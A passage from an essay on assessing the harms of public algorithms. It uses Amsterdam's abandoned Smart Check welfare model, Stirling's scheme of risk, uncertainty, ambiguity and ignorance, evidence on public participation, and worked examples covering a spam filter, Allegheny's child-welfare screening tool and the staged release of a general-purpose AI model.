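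The two versions may differ less on bias than they seem to. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a figure 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women wrongly flagged. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time, so a careful analyst could call it inconclusive. De Koning's own summary was that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

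The Algorithm Register entry does not include the pilot's findings. The page was updated in September 2025, two years after the pilot, and now lists Smart Check as out of use. It still describes the model as the city had hoped it would be, fairer than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing cases.

### What ended the project

De Koning and others wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the pilot, because the risk of automating unequal treatment was unavoidable and the city had not shown that the system was necessary. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The city council agreed with his decision the following April.

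| When | Source of the warning | What it found | What the city did |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Participation Council | Discriminatory variables, disproportionate use of data, no democratic control | Removed variables and continued |
| May 2022 | City's bias test | Bias against non-Western applicants and men | Reweighted the data and continued |
| Early 2023 | De Zwart | Possible bias against combinations of groups, doubtful purpose | Started the pilot |
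| Late 2023 | Pilot results | New bias, more flags, no better selection | Stopped |

The measurements ended the project only because the city had made a political commitment that the system should not discriminate, and Groot Wassink could not show that it met this condition. He also told the city council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for a pilot that revealed "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also describes mounting political pressure. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, so it had no such results to defend.

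De Koning had also seen the same kind of measurement, the reweighted model's test results, as permission to continue. A bias test on old data was a poor guide to how the model would behave with new applicants. The live pilot was a much better guide, but by then real people were facing investigations.

The Participation Council needed only a few meetings to give its warning, 20 months before the alderman acted. Its members did not predict which groups the pilot would wrongly flag, and neither did de Zwart. But their main argument did not depend on that, because even a model with no gap between groups would have processed every applicant's data to find a small number of problems. The city never decided whether that was proportionate, because the bias results gave it a reason to stop first.

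The city had spent roughly €500,000 by its own estimate, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. If the projected savings had been real, they would have covered this in about three months, which helps explain why officials persisted. IJmker and a colleague thought the money could have paid for staff to contact residents in person.

### The caseworkers were biased too

While testing the first model, the analysts also measured bias in the caseworkers' decisions and found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Few organisations make this comparison before introducing an algorithm, and it supports the strongest reply to those who wanted Smart Check stopped. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, said that ending it was "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to a process with its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked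 why people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human staff.

They are right to compare the model with caseworkers rather than with perfection. In the pilot, though, the model was biased in the same direction as the caseworkers, against Dutch nationals and women, and it selected cases no better. The reply gives good reason to reform the old process but little reason to replace it with this model.

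Amsterdam's experience supports more testing of a safer kind. The city could have let caseworkers make every decision for another year while the model scored the same applications in the background. Investigators could then have re-examined a sample of the cases where the two disagreed. This would have given the city the direct comparison it lacked, and no applicant would have faced an investigation because of the model.

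Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to address rising living costs, the requirement that recipients document every change in their lives, and officials' distrust of recipients.

The city has been slow to address the caseworkers' bias. It promised a report, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times. A draft letter to the city council from Gemeente Amsterdam, the municipality, apparently written in 2024, lists the existing precautions: a second person checks every decision, and staff can take a course on working without prejudice. The draft's only reference to the Smart Check analysis's findings is a note to consider mentioning them.

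The same draft gives a reason to doubt that complaints would reveal the problem. Residents made 301 complaints about how welfare staff had treated them between 2021 and 2023, but the city did not sort them by type. Since 2020 it had registered only four with the word "discrimination" in the description. A woman whom a caseworker wrongly flagged could not know that this happened to women more often. The city learned this by counting across many applications, which it did only because it was building an algorithm.

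### Advice without a power to refuse

The Participation Council could advise the city but not stop it. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* lists Smart Check as an example of involving citizens and credits the council with "valuable input", but does not mention that the council asked the city to stop. Goelzer's fuller account reports the request and suggests that citizens' concerns ultimately led to the end of the project because the city council shared them. That overstates their influence, given that officials continued for 20 months and stopped after their own tests went badly. The city discontinued the Participation Council as of 2024.

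There is a fair case against giving such a body a veto. Nobody elected its members, and 15 people cannot speak for all of the roughly 35,000 residents on welfare, let alone for the taxpayers who fund it. A veto could also protect a biased process from a better replacement. But advisers can undermine their own position when officials are free to accept only part of their advice. The council's comments improved a system it opposed, and the city could then cite the consultation in arguing to go ahead.

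A power to delay would avoid most of these problems. If an advisory body representing the people affected formally objected, elected politicians would have to hold a public vote before officials could test the system on real applicants. In Amsterdam, this would have brought the question of proportionality before the city council in 2022, a year before its members learned of the project. The council might still have approved the pilot, but it would have had to answer the objection.

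Amsterdam involved residents for longer in another project. Open Research Amsterdam's *Citizen panel* describes a group the city set up in 2024 to help design image recognition for public spaces. The panel works with experts and officials throughout research and development. An earlier survey of residents about camera images from scanning cars had also guided the developers. The city wrote the description and does not list what the panel changed, so it is evidence of earlier and longer involvement, but not of greater power. Agreement may also be easier to reach when participants are helping to design a service than when it would investigate them.

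Opponents of another Dutch welfare system, SyRI, stopped it by going to court. The national system combined government data to identify possible welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts that the human rights organisation NJCM and others sued the state, and that a court in The Hague ruled against the system in February 2020. The court based its decision on the right to private life, which is close to the Participation Council's complaint about disproportionate use of data. Unlike the council, which could only write a letter, the court could enforce its decision.

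### How far one case reaches

Amsterdam was unusually open with the journalists, giving them its models and documents and running their tests on data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. But it could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results, and outsiders had to trust the totals it returned. One short pilot with a badly set threshold cannot show that every welfare algorithm will be unfair, or that more consultation would have produced a better one. It also cannot show how the city would have treated the council's objection if the pilot had gone well.

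*Applied and Filtered* (2026), which uses five years of real decisions to audit a public employment system, finds few independent evaluations of algorithms that public bodies have put to use. Researchers therefore cannot yet say whether Amsterdam's reversal between test and pilot is common.

In October 2023, between the Smart Check pilot and the decision to stop the project, the city told the local audit office that giving up algorithms was neither possible nor desirable, and cited automated parking checks as a benefit (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). But Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

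National policy has moved towards allowing such systems. *Motie van het lid Ergin* (Ergin, 2025), a parliamentary motion, records the Dutch government's new view that automated risk selection needs no specific law if consequences follow only after meaningful human review. Smart Check would probably have qualified, since an employee was supposed to check each flag before an investigation began. Such a rule would not have required the city to decide whether the selection was proportionate.

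Bits of Freedom's *AVG Onderzoek* (2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch municipalities, urges them to examine whether they need an algorithm at all before introducing one, even if it would only support staff. In March 2022, before the analysts had run their first bias test, the Participation Council had asked Amsterdam to consider the same question.

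## Which method suits which situation

Amsterdam lacked data on how often Smart Check wrongly flagged people, but it could collect that data by counting errors. There was also no agreement on whether it was proportionate to process every applicant's data, which counting could not resolve. These two gaps call for different methods. Andy Stirling's idea of uncertainty is part of a larger scheme for telling such gaps apart.

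### Stirling's two questions

For any possible harm, Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, asks how well people know the probabilities and how far they agree on what the outcomes are. The answers give four conditions:

| | Clear, agreed outcomes | Disputed or unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm basis for probabilities | Risk | Ambiguity |
| No firm basis for probabilities | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

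Quantitative methods suit risk in this narrow sense, where assessors have good records and agree on what they are counting. Stirling's *Keep it complex* (2010) gives airline safety statistics and familiar diseases as examples. But numbers can mislead even in a mature field. The article compares 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude, and together they could support almost any ranking of the technologies.

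Uncertainty covers cases such as ransom attacks that use AI. Quantitative methods still help in these cases if analysts report ranges, while qualitative work supplies the scenarios. The philosopher Dominic Roser objects that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no practical difference. According to *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, he argues that policymakers almost always have some probability and should use the best one available, even if it is poorly supported. Stirling accepts that people can always produce a probability, but argues that experts will produce different ones and that calculation cannot show which to adopt. An official can follow both by acting on her best guess after checking whether another expert's guess would change the decision.

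Ambiguity means that people disagree about what counts as harm or which harms matter most, and the disagreement can continue after the event. A study of food safety will not satisfy someone who opposes genetically modified crops because of their effect on small farmers. Epistemological methods suit this situation because they examine the categories of harm, and qualitative methods help by bringing out the competing views.

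In multicriteria mapping, a technique for ambiguity, each participant scores the options on several criteria and decides how much weight each criterion deserves. Suppose a county is comparing two tools for screening reports of child abuse. Tool X scores 80 out of 100 for finding children in danger and 40 for sparing families needless investigations, while tool Y scores 60 and 70. Tool X comes out ahead for participants who give the first criterion more than 60% of the weight, and tool Y for those who give it less. The county then knows which value judgement divides people. Stirling used the technique with leading science advisers in a 1999 study of genetically modified crops. By his account, civil servants told him the results would be useless, but the minister, Mo Mowlam, welcomed them.

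In a state of ignorance, nobody can even list the important outcomes. Stirling notes that people outside formal risk assessment were the first to notice signs of ozone depletion and of the group of brain diseases that includes BSE. Qualitative and epistemological methods suit this situation because they seek out people whom assessors tend to overlook. Reversible decisions also suit it, with measurement to show when to reverse them.

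These conditions apply to particular harms, so one system can involve several. An employer may know its hiring screen's error rate well, disagree with applicants about whether game scores are a fair basis for rejection, and have no idea what happens to people whom every employer's screen rejects. Stirling also stresses that the classification is subjective. A company that wants to avoid consultation has a reason to call everything "risk". An assessor can guard against this by asking several people, including some outside the company, to classify each harm separately. If they disagree about what the harm is, the company is dealing with ambiguity.

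### How analysis and deliberation fit together

An assessor who knows which methods fit must still decide when to use them. In 1996 a committee of the US National Research Council addressed this in *Understanding Risk*. It distinguished analysis, in which experts answer factual questions using methods that others can repeat, from deliberation, in which people discuss, reflect and try to persuade one another. Its central rule was that "Deliberation frames analysis and analysis informs deliberation".

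This differs from the usual sequence, in which experts finish their calculations and officials then explain them to the public. In East Liverpool, Ohio, officials ran test burns at a waste incinerator to reduce uncertainty about its risks, but the tests only increased the controversy. Some residents feared that by the time the tests ended, too much money would have gone into the incinerator for the government to refuse it, a concern that more accurate emissions figures could not address.

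A power company in Florida did better when it chose a site for a new plant. Its staff and an outside environmental group discussed which criteria mattered, and consultants applied them to the possible sites. They repeated this five times, refining the criteria and dropping sites in each round, until they had a preferred site and two alternatives.

Analysis can also show that a group does not yet know enough to decide. In 1992 and 1993, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) brought interested parties together to negotiate limits on the by-products of disinfecting drinking water. The group found that it knew too little about the untreated water in different regions, so it proposed provisional limits and a rule requiring large suppliers to collect the missing data. It planned to reconsider the limits a few years later. Although the process was sound, the wider political system later overturned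 the group's conclusions.

### How well participation has worked

The 1996 committee had little systematic evidence for its proposal. *Understanding Risk* concedes that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that there was no clear definition of success.

*The Quality of Stakeholder-Based Decisions* (Beierle, 2000) provides broader evidence from 239 coded case studies of public involvement in American environmental decisions, screened from more than 1,800. Most contained evidence that participants had improved the decision or added information, ideas or analysis. However, Beierle's team could not compare these decisions with similar ones made without participation. Case study authors may also prefer to write about successes, although Beierle checked for this bias and thought it made little difference.

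The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation*, part of a 2008 review, describes some closer comparisons. In one, 152 participants rated six conventional EPA rule-makings and eight that the parties had negotiated. The negotiated ones scored better on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the scientific analysis, but people challenged the resulting rules in court just as often. In another, people involved in managing 20 estuaries with a participatory programme reported more trust and agreement than those at 10 estuaries without one, but cooperated less in practice.

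According to the review, participation improves results on average but sometimes makes them worse. One caveat in the review is that researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it. This evidence supports involving people early, though much of it is participants' opinions of their own work.

One of the few experiments gives reason to doubt public acceptance as a sign of quality. The researcher gave 378 people the same facts about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Those who read that the public had helped to make the decision supported it more than those who read that experts had made it. An organisation could therefore gain support for a decision by announcing a public consultation, even if the consultation had no effect on the decision.

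Almost all these studies concern the environment, so their results may not fully apply to algorithms. People scored by an algorithm may not know it exists, whereas people who live beside an estuary can see it.

### The three families compared

The entries for cost and speed in this comparison are rough judgements, since both depend heavily on the case:

| | Quantitative | Qualitative | Epistemological |
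|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Produces figures that others can check, but may measure the wrong thing | Finds what to measure, but seldom how common it is | Questions the categories and labels behind a figure |
| Elicitation | None for fairness metrics; formal expert estimates for risk models | Interviews, workshops and reviews | Asks whom assessors left out or disbelieved, but has few set procedures |
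| Philosophical grounding | Clear about probability, often silent about what counts as harm | Varies; many documents state no theory of harm | Explicit, and its main strength |
| Cost | Low with good records, high when experts must supply the estimates | Moderate, mainly people's time | Low for a review of categories, high for fieldwork or archives |
| Speed | Hours for a metric, months for a risk model | Days for a document, weeks or months for interviews | Days for a set of questions, months for historical research |
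| Typical failure | A precise answer to the wrong question | The organisation records concerns and ignores them | Doubts multiply without a ranking or a decision |

The typical failures of each family of methods suggest how to combine them. Interviews can reveal that a metric measures the wrong thing, and metrics can show which concerns affect the most people. Neither can make an organisation act on a concern. Hazard analysis methods such as STPA help by turning a concern into a requirement, but somebody still needs the authority to enforce it.

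How much of this work is worth doing depends on the decision. *Understanding Risk* suggests a routine for frequent decisions with narrow effects, such as minor pollution permits, as long as a broad group helps design the routine, people can appeal, and someone reviews it periodically. A unique decision with very wide effects, such as where to bury nuclear waste, may need broad participation at every step. Repeated decisions with wide effects fall in between, because some of the work can become routine but each case may raise new issues.

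### A spam filter with ample error data

A spam filter is a nearly pure case of risk. Users report mistakes every day, and most people agree on what a mistake is. The assessor should first ask users how much worse it is to lose a real message than to receive an unwanted one, then measure both kinds of error, choose a setting, and keep monitoring it. Suppose an email service receives 80,000 real messages and 20,000 spam messages a day, and can choose between two settings:

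| Setting | Real messages lost | Spam delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 200 |
| Lenient | 16 | 1,000 |

The lenient setting saves 64 real messages but delivers 800 more spam messages. It is better if losing one real message is worse than receiving 12.5 spam messages. A short survey could show whether most users think so, and a spam folder lets them appeal against individual decisions.

The assessor should return to the first step if the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 50 of the 80 lost messages are among the 1,000 written in a minority language. The filter loses 5% of real messages in that language and about 0.04% of the rest. The overall rate of 0.1% does not show this, and the survey may have included few speakers of the language. The assessor should ask speakers what they are missing, since a lost hospital letter is worse than a lost newsletter. A sudden rise in errors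 overall probably means that spammers have changed their methods, so the assessor needs to go back only to the measurements.

### A tool that scores families

Since August 2016, staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used a predictive model to help decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate (Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The model estimates the probability of safety problems so serious that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024).

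The county has plenty of data, but the main difficulty is ambiguity. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that "neglect" can cover anything from inadequate housing to poor hygiene. A court-ordered removal is also only a stand-in for harm to a child, just as spending was a stand-in for health need in the hospital algorithm.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 reports, and judges remove 40 children in each because they are in danger. In the poorer neighbourhood, judges remove another 40 because of bad housing. A model that predicts removals perfectly will give families in the poorer neighbourhood an average score of 8%, against 4% in the other, even though the same number of children are in danger in each.

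A county considering such a tool could work in this order:

1. Before buying or building anything, ask parents, young people who have been in care, and caseworkers which harms matter, including the harm of a needless investigation, and whether the county should score families at all.
2. Examine the outcome that the model would predict, and who decides when it has occurred.
3. Measure errors for each group and compare them with the caseworkers' errors.
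4. Run the model in the background while caseworkers make every decision, which Amsterdam did not do.
5. Show the scores to some teams and study how their decisions change.

If the second step shows that housing explains many removals, the county should return to the first step and ask whether these families need help with rent more than an investigation. If the third step shows a gap between groups, the county should check the outcome again before adjusting the model, because the gap may come from the courts' decisions.

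Results from the last step can be encouraging. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) found that Allegheny's tool reduced the gaps between Black and white children in how often reports led to an investigation and how often children were removed from home. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) lists two of the three researchers among the model's developers, so an independent replication would be valuable. A smaller gap also does not show that removal was the right outcome to predict.

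Staff may pay little attention to many of the scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers noticed very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm relied too heavily on a family's past and lacked context. If a county finds the same pattern, it should return to the first step and ask what the tool is for. Training staff to follow the scores would be a mistake if the caseworkers are right about the missing context.

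Families could supply some of that context if they saw their scores. When Medical Xpress published its report, Larimer County in Colorado was testing a similar tool and planned to show families the results, while Oregon did not share the numbers from its tool.

### A new general-purpose model

A developer about to release a new general-purpose model faces uncertainty about the harms it can foresee and ignorance about the rest. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) favour numerical estimates, but want analysts to build scenarios first and accept descriptive ratings where numbers are not feasible.

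*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, warns that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world. It treats quantitative risk assessment for AI as an open area of research. A developer should therefore not start with a benchmark score and work out afterwards what it means. A better order, with the findings that should interrupt it, would be:

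| Step | Finding that sends the developer back |
|---|---|
| 1. Write scenarios with outside specialists and people whom earlier models harmed | Reviewers name a serious harm that no scenario covers: consult more widely and repeat the step |
| 2. Decide in advance which results would stop the release | People disagree about which harms are tolerable: return to the scenarios and ask who would bear each harm |
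| 3. Test the model and estimate the parts of each scenario that trials can inform | The model can do something dangerous that nobody expected: write new scenarios |
| 4. Release the model to a small group in a form the developer can withdraw | Users find a new use or suffer an unexpected harm: suspend that use and return to the scenarios |
| 5. Widen access in stages | Incidents exceed the limit: return to the previous stage |

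The developer should share responsibility for the second step. Touzet and colleagues leave the acceptable level of risk to democratic deliberation and suggest that regulators compare developers' results with limits set in advance.

The fourth step is to ask how reversible a choice is and how easily people could change direction later, which is Stirling's advice for conditions of ignorance. A developer that publishes a model's files cannot recall the copies, so it needs stronger evidence before release than one that runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off.

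A small release is only weak evidence that a system is safe. If none of 1,000 users is seriously harmed in a month, the true monthly rate of serious harm could still be 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 people harmed among 100 million similar users. The developer should widen access gradually and watch especially closely when new users differ from earlier ones.

### Checklists, incompatible theories and small budgets

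Any recommended order of work can become a checklist. An organisation can hold the interviews, calculate the metrics, ask a philosopher for comments and still do what it had already planned. *Public involvement usually leads to better environmental decision making* (2008), a news release about the National Research Council's review, urges agencies to treat participation as more than a legal formality. Stirling adds that even sincere organisers can shut down debate by pressing participants at a structured event for a consensus.

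The rules for going back a step offer some protection because they commit an organisation to changing its plans if it finds certain problems. If none of a company's last 20 assessments led it to go back a step, an outside reviewer should ask why. Organisations can also publish disagreements instead of negotiating a single view. The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee explains in its reports how members' recommendations differ, and it still sets an interest rate. These measures make hollow assessments easier to detect, but they cannot make managers take the process seriously.

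A more theoretical objection is that the families rest on incompatible ideas of knowledge. Budish, who prefers dialogue to calculation, tells policymakers to choose between them. The two approaches do compete if each is treated as the final authority on the same question. But a false positive rate and an argument about who defined "positive" address different questions, so an assessor can accept both without having a single theory of knowledge.

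California's experience shows that the two kinds of knowledge can be combined within a project, but that people outside it may still refuse to recognise one of them. In the early 1990s, the state began a project to rank environmental risks, and participants asked for a committee on environmental justice. The committee objected that ranking gave too little weight to communities that already bore more than their share of pollution. The project kept its ranking but paid more attention to how risks were distributed. Its conclusions later failed in the wider political system, where opponents argued that including certain risks to people's welfare was unscientific.

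Small organisations may accept all this but be unable to afford it. *Understanding Risk* argues that most decisions need little extra work, and that early discussion can save money by preventing long disputes over analyses of the wrong question. This is plausible for a nuclear waste site, but the committee offers it as a judgement, without comparing costs. The committee also admits that opponents can delay a decision by asking for more discussion.

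Small organisations would do better to share the work. A trade association could commission one audit of a hiring screen that hundreds of small firms use, and pay rejected applicants to help design the audit. Each firm would then only need to check that its jobs resemble those in the audit, offer a human review, and report complaints to the association. Allegheny County already helps other places decide whether a predictive model is appropriate for them.

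A small county can borrow Allegheny's methods, but it still has to examine its own records and talk to its own families, because local courts, housing and policing affect what a child-welfare score means. If it cannot afford to do that, it has a good reason not to use a scoring tool.
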